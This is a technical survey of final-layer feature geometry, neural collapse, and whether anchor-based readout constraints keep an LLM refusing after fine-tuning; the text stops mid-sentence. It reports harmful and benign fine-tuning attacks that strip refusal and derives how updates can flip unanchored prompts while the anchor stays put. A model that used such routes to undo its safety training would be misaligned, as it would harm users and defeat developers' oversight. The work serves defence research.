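# Final-Layer Feature Geometry and Whether Readout Constraints Withstand Fine-Tuning

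## Hidden states, the readout and neural collapse

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the model condenses the text so far into a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the final hidden state. A single matrix, the readout, then turns that vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Many papers call this matrix the unembedding.

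Developers often train a finished model further on new data, which can undo behaviour they wanted to keep, such as refusing to help with a crime. One kind of remedy is to record the model's final hidden states on a few prompts before the new training starts, then add a penalty that grows as those states move. This kind of penalty is called a readout constraint, and the chosen prompts are called anchors. Anchors can only be a tiny sample of the requests a model should refuse, so the method is useful only if limiting movement in their hidden states also limits it for prompts outside the sample.

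Late in training, the vectors just before an image classifier's last layer cluster by class, until all the training pictures of cats sit at nearly the same point. Researchers call this neural collapse. If the prompts that a language model refuses clustered in the same way, a few anchors, or even one, might represent all the rest.

### From hidden state to next token

A classifier has two parts. All the layers except the last form a feature map, which turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$. The last layer is linear and computes $z = Wh(x) + b$, where $W$ has one row and $b$ has one entry per class. The classifier picks the class with the largest entry of $z$. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) describe image classifiers this way in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Language models have the same structure, with the text so far as the input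 and the tokens of the vocabulary as the classes. Next-token prediction is therefore a classification task, as Wu and Papyan point out in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024). Many language models leave out $b$, so $z = Wh$.

The entries of $z$ are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

For any two tokens $t$ and $s$, $\log(p_t/p_s) = z_t - z_s$, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, illustrates this with the sentence "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Raising both logits equally doesn't change which word is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can. The margin is the desired token's logit minus the largest logit among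 the other tokens. If it is positive, greedy decoding picks the desired token.

Nearly all current models normalise the vector between the last transformer block and the readout. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Two vectors that point the same way but differ in length therefore come out nearly identical. The term "final hidden state" refers to different vectors in different papers. Xu uses it for the vector before normalisation, whereas Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use it for the vector after. Here $h$ means the vector after normalisation, because the equation $z = Wh$ is exact for that vector. A constraint on the vector before normalisation also penalises changes of length that barely affect the output.

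A transformer computes a final hidden state for each input token. It uses only the last of these to generate text, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains. In a chat model, the last token is usually not part of the user's message, because the software wraps each request in a template that ends with tokens marking the start of the assistant's turn. In Llama 3.1, the last token is a line break.

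The state at that position gives only the probabilities for the first token of the response. After picking that token, the model appends it to the text and computes a new final hidden state at the new position. To compute it, the attention layers use vectors from inside the network at earlier positions, but not the old final hidden state, which goes only into the readout. Two models could have exactly the same state at the end of a prompt, and so agree on the first token, but still differ on the second.

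The first few tokens of a response nevertheless strongly affect whether a model refuses. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When they forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also compared base and safety-trained models token by token and found that the two differ far more over the first few response tokens than over later ones. These results make the end of the prompt a sensible place to put a constraint, but they don't fully justify one, since the forced opening was several tokens long and a first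 token of "I" can also begin "I can help with that".

### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusal

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller dataset, usually pairs of prompts and desired responses. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each response token given the prompt and the response tokens before it. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for a large model, so many people instead use the method introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021).

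LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $M$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, so the layer uses $M + BA$. The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins. Hu and colleagues applied the correction only to the attention layers, as does much later work. In that case the readout $W$ stays fixed, and fine-tuning can change the logits only by changing the hidden state $h$. Full fine-tuning can also change $W$, so the logits can change even if $h$ does not.

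Refusal is the running example because it is valuable and breaks easily. Harmful fine-tuning uses data that include compliant answers to harmful requests. Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary task data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines a benign dataset as one with no harmful content and no examples of refusal. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed on two models that both kinds of fine-tuning can weaken refusal. The table shows the share of harmful test instructions for which each model's answer received the worst possible harmfulness score, before and after fine-tuning. The values before fine-tuning vary because the datasets came with different system prompts.

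| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents.

The problem persists in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on benign data to produce 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declines a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it starts to lay out a plan for the robbery. When it is instead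 given the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it still declines.

Evidence conflicts on whether fine-tuning on maths data is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K alone caused substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and in the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The dataset and base model match, so the difference must lie in the training recipe or in how the two groups tested for harm. Knowing which dataset will be used is therefore not enough to predict whether refusal will survive fine-tuning.

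The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. Some papers report a harmful score or a harmful compliance rate, which mean nearly the same thing. Figures from different papers are hard to compare directly because research groups judge harm in different ways. Qi, Zeng and colleagues counted only answers that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for harm, while other groups use a yes-or-no classifier.

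### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers, using three kinds of network and seven datasets, and kept training after the networks had practically stopped making mistakes on the training images. They call this stretch the terminal phase of training. The error stays at about zero throughout, but the loss keeps falling, and the geometry of the last layer becomes strikingly simple. Write $C$ for the number of classes, $\mu_c$ for the mean feature vector of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ for the average of all the class means. The networks moved towards four properties:

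1. Within-class spread vanishes. Every training image of class $c$ ends up with a feature vector close to $\mu_c$.
2. The class means spread out symmetrically. Measured from $\mu_G$, they all have the same length, and every pair has the same cosine, $-1/(C-1)$.
3. The readout lines up with the means. Each row of $W$ points in the direction of $\mu_c - \mu_G$ for its own class, with one common scale factor.
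4. The decision becomes a nearest-mean rule. The classifier picks the class whose mean is closest to $h$.

Three classes are enough to see how this works. Take the class means, measured from their centre, to be

$$m_1 = (1,\,0),\quad m_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad m_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

These are unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, and each pair has cosine $-1/2$, which is $-1/(C-1)$ for $C = 3$. No three directions can all be further apart, and a similar limit holds for any number of classes. The squared length of the sum of $C$ unit vectors is $C + C(C-1)\bar{c}$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine over pairs. This cannot be negative, so $\bar{c}$ is at least $-1/(C-1)$. The arrangement that reaches this limit with all cosines equal is a simplex equiangular tight frame.

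Now let the rows of the readout be $s\,m_1$, $s\,m_2$ and $s\,m_3$ for some scale $s$. An input of class 1 has $h = m_1$, its logits are $s$, $-s/2$ and $-s/2$, and its margin is $1.5s$. With $s = 2$ the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.91, and with $s = 4$ it gives 0.995. The prediction is correct in both cases, so training can keep lowering the loss by increasing $s$ long after the last error is gone. The fourth property also follows, because the squared distance from $h$ to $m_c$ is $\|h\|^2 + 1 - 2\,h \cdot m_c$, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest logit. Papyan and colleagues prove more generally that, given the first two properties, a readout that is optimal for the collapsed features must have the other two.

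Wu and Papyan set out four conditions under which collapse usually appears. The number of classes must be at most one more than the dimension of $h$, because the symmetric arrangement of $K$ vectors needs $K-1$ dimensions (three vectors needed a plane). Each class should have the same number of examples. The labels must be clean, meaning that identical or near-identical inputs never have different labels. Training must continue past zero error. Pre-training a language model violates all four conditions. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens but a hidden state of only a few thousand dimensions. Some tokens are vastly more common than others. Most models make at most a few passes over their data. The labels aren't clean either. Over half the sequences in TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, start with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three-quarters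 of those cases, so no amount of training will bring the error on that prediction to zero.

The obstacle seems to lie more in the data and the length of training than in the transformer architecture. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that when deep transformers are trained with a penalty on large weights, the lowest-loss solutions are approximately collapsed, and the approximation improves with depth. Earlier proofs mostly treated the features as free variables, as if a network could map each input to any feature vector. The newer theorem covers the whole network, but it assumes balanced classes and a single label for each distinct context. It also applies only to the lowest-loss solutions, which training may not reach.

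Two further points matter for using collapse as a predictor. First, collapse is gradual. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its features begin to show before the terminal phase and then sharpen. Second, Papyan and colleagues saw within-class spread vanish on training images, and this may not carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a standard ResNet18 trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images, and that in several settings stronger collapse on the training set accompanied worse test performance. This matters for a readout constraint because it has to work on prompts outside the training set, where collapse is weakest.

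### The conjecture

In next-token training, the theory of collapse applies to token classes, where a token class is the set of all contexts that precede the same next token. A developer who wants to preserve refusal cares instead about a behaviour class, the set of all prompts that should get the same kind of response. Next-token training does not label prompts as ones to refuse, and the two kinds of class overlap only because refusals have stock openings. If nearly all refusals begin with "I", then at the last position of the prompt nearly all the harmful requests belong to one token class, and there is some reason to expect training to draw their states together. But that class also contains every other context in which "I" comes next, including many prompts that get helpful answers.

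The closest thing to a direct argument for anchoring a behaviour class comes from Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*. Their method penalises changes to the final hidden states of a few harmful prompts, and they report that a single anchor was enough to keep harmful answers rare. To explain why, they measured average squared distances from the anchor in the final hidden state, which were about 2.5 for harmful prompts the constraint had not used and 6.8 for harmless prompts. They conclude that harmful requests occupy a compact region around the anchor, and that holding the centre in place also holds the rest of the region. They do not present this as neural collapse, and it only loosely resembles the first property. Taking square roots, a typical harmful prompt was about 0.6 times as far from the anchor as a harmless one, whereas under full collapse the distance would be zero.

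The strict form of the conjecture assumes that before fine-tuning, every prompt $x$ in a behaviour class has the same final hidden state, $h(x) = \mu$. If one anchor prompt's state is then held at $\mu$ while fine-tuning changes the rest of the network, the other prompts in the class should stay near $\mu$ and, with an unchanged readout, keep the same first token. This does not follow from collapse before fine-tuning alone. The earlier layers compute $\mu$ differently for different prompts, so a change of weights can move one prompt's state away from $\mu$ while the anchor's stays fixed. The conjecture therefore also requires fine-tuning to move the states of a class together.

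## Working out what a constraint on a few hidden states fixes

A readout constraint acts directly on its anchors and only indirectly on every other prompt. Elementary algebra, starting from the definitions of the logits and the penalty, separates the two effects and shows where the conjecture needs evidence. This derivation does not come from a published paper.

### At the anchor

Suppose fine-tuning leaves the readout unchanged. Write $h_0(x)$ for a prompt's final hidden state before fine-tuning and $h_1(x)$ for the state afterwards. Let $w_r$ be the readout's row for the first token of a refusal, and $w_c$ the row for the first token of a compliant answer. The margin of refusal over compliance is

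$$m(x) = (w_r - w_c)\cdot h(x).$$

If fine-tuning moves the state of an anchor $a$ by a distance $e$, the margin changes by the dot product of $w_r - w_c$ with that movement. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$|m_1(a) - m_0(a)| \le \|w_r - w_c\|\, e.$$

A move of a given length reduces the margin most when it points from $w_r$ towards $w_c$, and a move perpendicular to that direction doesn't change the margin. Dividing the margin by $\|w_r - w_c\|$ gives the distance $\rho$ from the state to the boundary where the two tokens tie. As long as $e$ is smaller than $\rho(a)$, the refusal token still has the higher logit at the anchor. With a full vocabulary, the relevant $\rho$ is the smallest of these distances over all rival tokens. The nearest boundary may not belong to the rival with the highest logit, because a rival whose row differs greatly from $w_r$ can close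 its logit gap faster as the state moves.

The penalty limits $e$ but does not make it zero. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues minimise $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}$, where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the squared distance between an anchor's current and recorded states, averaged over the anchors. $L_{\text{safe}}$ starts at zero, so if the total loss is no higher at the end of training than at the start, the final $L_{\text{safe}}$ is at most the fall in the task loss divided by $\lambda$. For example, with their $\lambda$ of 50 and a task loss that falls from 2 to 1, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is at most 0.02. If there is only one anchor, its state can have moved by at most $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$. With eight anchors, their default, one could have moved by up to $\sqrt{8 \times 0.02} = 0.4$ if the others did not move.

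These figures assume that the penalty sums the squared differences over the state's coordinates, as the formula in *Safety Anchor* does. But the paper's text calls the penalty a mean squared error, and common software functions with that name average over coordinates. For a state with 4,096 coordinates, averaging would allow 64 times as much drift at the same $\lambda$.

### From the anchor to other prompts

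For any other prompt $x$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|h_1(x) - h_0(a)\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\|h_1(x) - h_1(a)\|}_{\text{new spread}} \;+\; \underbrace{\|h_1(a) - h_0(a)\|}_{\text{anchor drift}}.$$

If the right-hand side is less than $\rho(a)$, then $x$ must still favour refusal, because its new state lies closer to the anchor's old state than the boundary does. The penalty controls the drift but not the other term, the spread after fine-tuning, because it does not include $x$.

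Collapse before fine-tuning limits the old spread. Let $d(x) = h_1(x) - h_0(x)$ be the movement of each state. The new spread is at most the old spread plus $\|d(x) - d(a)\|$, the size of the difference between the movements of $x$ and $a$. Full collapse makes the old spread zero but doesn't limit this difference, so collapse alone isn't sufficient to limit the new spread.

Collapse isn't strictly necessary either. The margin of $x$ changes by $(w_r - w_c)\cdot d(x)$, and $\|d(x)\|$ is at most $\|d(x) - d(a)\| + e$. If $x$ moves as the anchor does, the model still refuses it as long as it started far enough from the boundary, even if it started far from the anchor. The constraint carries over from one prompt to another because their hidden states move together, and a tight cluster helps because its members start about as far from the boundary as the anchor does.

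Lu, Sha and colleagues justify the transfer by the continuity of neural representations, but continuity concerns nearby inputs to one fixed network. Their anchor was a question about making a bomb, which is quite different as an input from other harmful prompts in the set, such as questions about counterfeit money and glue-sniffing. The network mapped these prompts to similar hidden states, but fine-tuning changes that mapping. Their more relevant evidence is a plot made after constrained training, in which harmful prompts still cluster around the anchor. The plot is a two-dimensional projection that keeps the directions of greatest variance, so it could miss a small movement towards compliance.

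### A worked example

Suppose a state has two coordinates, and let $w_r = (1, 0)$ and $w_c = (0, 1)$. The margin is then the first coordinate minus the second, and $\|w_r - w_c\| = \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The anchor is at $(3, 1)$, prompt A at $(2.6, 1.2)$ and prompt B at $(2.0, 1.6)$. All three have positive margins, which favour refusal. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the anchor in place and moves A and B a distance of 0.4 towards compliance, in the direction of $w_c - w_r$. Each loses $0.4 \times 1.41 = 0.57$ of its margin.

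| Prompt | Margin before | Distance to boundary before | State after | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 2.0 | 1.41 | (3.00, 1.00) | 2.0 |
| A | 1.4 | 0.99 | (2.32, 1.48) | 0.83 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.28 | (1.72, 1.88) | −0.17 |

Only B flips. The penalty is zero throughout, since the anchor hasn't moved.

The spread inequality correctly flags B here. Before training, B was 1.17 from the anchor, less than the anchor's distance of 1.41 to the boundary. After training, B is 1.56 away, so the guarantee no longer applies to it. A is 0.84 away after training, so the guarantee still applies. If we had measured the spread only before training, we would have concluded that both prompts were safe.

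The argument still fails under collapse. If A and B both start at exactly $(3, 1)$, each has a margin of 2.0, and a shift of 0.4 flips neither. A shift of 1.5 takes 2.12 off the margin and flips both, again without moving the anchor. Collapse makes the two prompts equally hard to flip, but it doesn't stop them from moving independently of the anchor.

### Shared parameters and the tangent kernel

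Fine-tuning can't move hidden states one at a time. It changes weights that every prompt uses, and this is what could keep a cluster together. Let $\theta$ be the trainable parameters, which for LoRA are the entries of $A$ and $B$. A small change $\Delta\theta$ moves the state of $x$ by about $J(x)\,\Delta\theta$, where each row of the matrix $J(x)$ is the gradient of one coordinate of the state. The tangent kernel measures how far the gradients of two inputs overlap:

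$$K(x, x') = J(x)\,J(x')^\top.$$

Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, write the effect of one training step on another input's features in terms of this kernel. For a gradient step of size $\eta$ on a training example $u$, with the usual cross-entropy loss, it becomes

$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\eta\, K(x, u)\, W^\top (p_u - y_u),$$

where $p_u$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y_u$ has a 1 for the target token and zeros elsewhere. The factor after the kernel, together with the minus sign, is a pull towards the target token's row of the readout and away from the rows of the tokens that the model currently predicts. The kernel determines how much of that pull reaches $x$, and in what direction. If $K(x,u)$ equals $K(a,u)$ for every training example, $x$ and the anchor move together.

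The penalty acts through the same kernel. Once a single anchor $a$ has drifted by a vector $\delta$, the penalty's part of the next step moves $x$ by about $-2\eta\lambda K(x,a)\,\delta$, so it affects $x$ only to the extent that $x$ shares gradients with the anchor. The penalty has no effect on the first step, because $\delta$ is still zero.

Each prompt's position along the line from refusal to compliance is a single number. Suppose the gradients of this number for $x$ and for the anchor both have length 1, with cosine $c$ between them. A step at right angles to the anchor's gradient leaves the anchor still but can move $x$ by up to $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times the step's length. That is 44% of what an unrestricted step could do when $c = 0.9$, and 14% when $c = 0.99$. Keeping the anchor still guarantees that $x$ doesn't move only if $c = 1$.

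That is the worst case, and training may not produce it. Suppose instead that the training data alone would push the anchor and $x$ equally, by 4 units towards compliance, and that the penalty cancels the anchor's movement. The correction that moves the anchor back by 4 moves $x$ back by $4c$, which leaves $x$ with a net shift of $4(1-c)$. With $c = 0.9$ the shift is 0.4, as in the example above, and B flips. With $c = 0.95$ it is 0.2, and B keeps a margin of 0.12. With $c = 0.7$ it is 1.2, enough to flip A as well. If the data push $x$ further than they push the anchor, the penalty does not correct the extra movement.

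A real penalty holds all the coordinates of the anchor's state, which is a stronger condition. When $K(a,a)$ is invertible, the freedom left to $x$ after a step that keeps the anchor still is

$$K(x,x) - K(x,a)\,K(a,a)^{-1}K(a,x).$$

This is zero when every gradient of $x$ is a combination of the anchor's gradients. More anchors can shrink it further if they add gradients that the first anchor lacked. But one anchor in a model with 4,096-dimensional states imposes at most 4,096 conditions on the update, while a rank-16 LoRA correction to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 parameters, so these counts alone give no reason to expect $x$ to stay fixed.

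Lu, Sha and colleagues make a similar point about other defences. They ran LoRA at rank 1 with one of its two vectors frozen at random values, which restricted training to a random subset of the possible updates. Harmful fine-tuning still succeeded in all eight trials, with harmful scores above 65%, and the eight updates were almost at right angles to one another. They conclude that too many different updates produce harmful behaviour for a constraint on weights or middle layers to block them all, and that the final hidden state is a bottleneck because every such update must act through it. This is correct for the anchor, since with a fixed readout its first token can't change unless its final state does. But every other prompt has its own final state, and some of the many possible updates can change that state without changing the anchor's. If a single anchor protects other prompts in practice,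 it must be because their gradients overlap with the anchor's, or because ordinary training uses only a few of the possible updates.

### Evidence that inputs move together

There is good evidence for overlap within a class in image classifiers. Seleznova and colleagues describe a block pattern in which the kernel is largest for an input with itself ($\kappa_d$), smaller for two inputs of the same class ($\kappa_c$) and smaller again for inputs of different classes. Their training equations assume this pattern, balanced classes and a squared-error loss. The equations imply that the gap between two training inputs of the same class changes at a rate proportional to $\kappa_d - \kappa_c$ times the difference between the two inputs' errors. If $\kappa_c$ is close to $\kappa_d$, the gap changes slowly even when the errors differ.

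Harmful fine-tuning creates this kind of difference because the training examples have compliant targets while the penalty pulls the anchor back to refusal. Nearly all of the cohesion must then come from the kernel.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove that the kernel's block pattern leads to neural collapse under some further conditions. In experiments with three types of network on three image datasets, they found that some networks classified about as well as the others without collapsing, and concluded that the block pattern is more common than collapse. A collapse score is therefore an indirect guide to the property that a readout constraint needs. They also note that kernel values in real networks vary a good deal around the block averages, which matters when the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 decides whether B flips.

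For refusal in language models, the block pattern needs separate evidence. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and studied why the models also began to refuse harmless ones, such as "How to kill a python process". They estimated the tangent kernel for the first token's logits, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 that only looked harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The overlap between the harmful prompts and those that only looked harmful was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training.

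They then added a training stage that pushed harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes apart at a middle layer, which substantially reduced the kernel between them. When the same refusal training followed, less refusal spilled over to the lookalikes. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, compliance with the lookalikes in PHTest, a test set the extra stage hadn't used, rose from 75% to 86%, and the share of harmful prompts that got a safe response rose from 72% to 81%. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that gradient overlap governs how refusal spreads, though the extra stage may have changed other things too. It also suggests that if the overlap is strong enough for anchoring to protect unseen harmful prompts, the same correction may push harmless lookalikes towards refusal.

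Lu, Xu and colleagues report the size of the kernel but not its direction, and two prompts can strongly affect each other's logits without moving them the same way. The paper's measurements contain a hint of this problem, because harmful-looking prompts overlapped more with ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts did with one another.

A method for detecting harmful prompts provides evidence about direction. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) paired prompts with the reply "Sure" and computed the gradient of the loss in Llama-2-7B-Chat. It used two harmful and two safe prompts to select the rows and columns of the weight matrices where the harmful gradients agreed with each other and the safe ones did not. This step overstates the agreement because it compared each harmful gradient with an average that included it. Even two unrelated gradients of equal length would have a cosine of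 0.71 with their own average. The test on new prompts is more convincing. Similarity to the stored gradients separated harmful from safe prompts in the XSTest set with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.936, compared with 0.889 for Llama Guard, a model trained for the task.

So gradients from two harmful prompts carry information about many others, at least on selected parameters. But these are gradients of the loss, so they combine the kernel with the error on "Sure". A model that refuses harmful requests makes nearly the same error on all of them, which would make the gradients more similar even if the prompts' hidden states responded rather differently to a change in weights. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that cosine similarity between such gradients is prone to a directional bias.

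We can also test the argument on a single linear layer, where the algebra is exact. Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, collected the inputs to each layer while a model solved maths problems, then allowed only updates $\Delta M$ that give zero when multiplied by those inputs. A new input $v$ splits into a part in the span of the stored inputs and a remainder, and the update acts only on the remainder. The constraint therefore also protects new inputs that are close to a linear combination of stored ones.

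This worked for reasoning, including on benchmarks that had supplied no stored inputs, but it took a lot of data. In Qwen2.5-3B, the inputs to the attention projections have 2,048 dimensions, and on average about 1,350 directions carried 99% of the stored inputs' squared length. For most layers, Fang and colleagues' estimate of the remaining, unused directions became stable only beyond about 512 examples, each with many tokens. Eight anchors held at one position each supply eight vectors per layer, so they could cover refusal only if it depends on far fewer directions than mathematical reasoning does.

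All the kernel formulas above are approximations for small changes in the weights. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the approximation on 14 language tasks and found that it often describes fine-tuning when a prompt presents the task as predicting a missing word. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show how to make the approximation more likely to hold by penalizing distance from the starting weights. Under squared-error loss and smoothness assumptions, their bound on that distance levels off as training continues, whereas without the penalty it grows in proportion to training time. Ordinary readout constraints don't include this penalty.

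*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine above 0.99 between the initial and later kernels. A cosine of 0.99 still leaves a component equal to 14% of the kernel's overall size that the initial kernel does not explain, and this component could be concentrated in a few pairs of prompts. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that, over long training, curvature may also bend an update into safety-sensitive directions that it at first avoided.

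### Holding states or holding logits

A developer could penalise changes in the anchor's logits instead of its state. To compare the two, use the singular value decomposition of the readout, which picks out perpendicular directions $v_i$ in the space of hidden states and gives the factor $\sigma_i$ by which $W$ stretches each one. If the state changes by $\delta$, then

$$\|W\delta\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot\delta)^2.$$

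A penalty on the state weights every direction equally, whereas a penalty on the logits weights each direction $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$ and so hardly restrains movement where $\sigma_i$ is small. This is harmless for the anchor's own token, because a move of length 1 along $v_i$ changes the margin between any two tokens by at most $\sqrt2\,\sigma_i$.

Such directions exist in real models. According to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), the singular values of GPT-2's readout fall sharply towards zero at around the 755th of 768, so about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) follows Cancedda (2024) in using a broader definition, the "dark space", which is the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. That would be about 205 directions in a 4,096-dimensional model.

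A small singular value doesn't make a direction irrelevant, as Xu warns in the title of the paper. If the constraint applies to the vector before normalisation, the direction can also affect the logits indirectly. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron that adds a large component with almost no direct effect on the logits. The component makes the whole vector longer, so normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logit differences shrink.

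Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3 and the rest has length 4, for a total of 5. If the second part grows to 6, the total becomes 6.7 and normalisation shrinks every margin by about a quarter, so a margin of 2.0 becomes 1.49. Greedy decoding still picks refusal, but with only two candidate tokens its probability drops from 88% to 82%, which matters if the model samples its replies. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds directions in other models that seem to adjust the model's confidence in this way. A constraint on the vector after normalisation detects the change directly, because the part that affects the logits has shrunk.

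Holding only the probabilities fixed is a still weaker constraint. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence even when no linear map relates their hidden states, even approximately. Their construction gives the two models different readouts, so it doesn't carry over directly to a frozen one. But even with a frozen readout, a hidden state can move substantially with little change in the probabilities. If the anchor's margin over its only serious rival falls from 20 to 10, the probability of refusal stays above 99.99% and the KL divergence is only about 0.00005. With the readout of the example above, the state has moved by at least 7.1. The anchor behaves as before, but it has lost half of its distance to the boundary,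 and that distance covered the spread of the other prompts.

Constraining hidden states has two advantages over penalizing logit changes when the aim is to protect prompts outside the anchor set. It preserves the anchor's full distance to the decision boundary, and it tightly constrains coordinates that a logit penalty would constrain only weakly. Constraining those coordinates does little to preserve the anchor's token, but it restricts more combinations of the shared parameters, which may limit how far the hidden states of other prompts move. The drawback is that it also penalizes harmless changes as the model learns its new task.

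### Premises to check

A claim that a few anchors protect a whole class of prompts rests on five premises.

1. **The readout and the final normalisation stay frozen.** If the readout rows change, the margin gains an extra term, the change in $w_r - w_c$ multiplied by the new state. With RMSNorm and learned weights near 1, a 4,096-dimensional state has a length of about 64, so a change of only 0.01 in the difference between the rows can alter the margin by 0.64. Some models use the same matrix to encode input tokens, and training the input embeddings in those models changes the readout too. A change in the normalisation weights matters if the penalty applies to the vector before normalisation.

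2. **The anchors barely move.** Compare each anchor's drift with its own distance to the nearest boundary. The average over anchors can hide one that has moved a long way.

3. **The cluster stays together during fine-tuning.** This requires measurements on prompts that the constraint did not use, taken after training as well as before. The new spread plus the anchor's drift should be smaller than the anchor's distance to the boundary. A prompt that fails this test may still refuse, so its own margin is worth checking as well.

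4. **The first tokens settle the response.** The bounds cover the choice of one token at one position. They extend to a whole answer only if the opening largely determines what follows, as experiments with forced refusals suggest.

5. **Users' prompts reach the model in the same template as the anchors.** A different system prompt, or different tokens at the start of the assistant's turn, gives the network a different input and reads the state at a different point. The anchor's recorded state then says nothing directly about that input, even if the user's request is word for word the same.

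## Measuring how tightly features cluster by class

Before fine-tuning starts, a developer can measure how far a class of prompts spreads around its anchor. The usual measures come from research on image classifiers and take only a few lines of code, but some give reassuring values regardless of what the model has learned.

### Collecting the states

1. **Choose the classes.** For token classes, the text supplies the labels, because the class of a state is the token that actually comes next. Behaviour classes need a labelled set of prompts, such as harmful requests and harmless ones. Label each prompt by the response it should get. Labels based on the model's own refusals would leave out the harmful prompts it already answers, and the class would look tighter than it is.

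2. **Choose the layer.** For a readout constraint, use the vector that the penalty holds. Neighbouring layers can differ a lot. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, mainly measured the layer before the last, and notes that a few coordinates with extreme values dominate the last layer of GPT-2. Distances there mostly reflect those coordinates.

3. **Choose the token position.** Token classes use every position in a text. A behaviour class uses only the end of the chat template, where the model picks the first token of its response.

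4. **Run the model on held-out inputs.** These are inputs that nobody used to train the model or to choose the anchors. Each class needs enough of them. Abrahao kept only tokens that came next at least 50 times, which left 500 to 560 token classes in a small sample of Wikipedia text and at least 24,000 in a large one.

5. **Compute the means and spreads.** Wu and Papyan make two passes over the data. The first averages the states of each class to get its mean $\mu$. The second averages the squared distances from that mean to get the class's variance $s$.

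### Comparing spread with distance

A variance is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the scale of the states. Doubling every state multiplies it by four. Measures of collapse therefore divide it by a squared distance between classes. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, do this for one pair of classes at a time. If the two means are a distance $d$ apart, the class-distance normalised variance is

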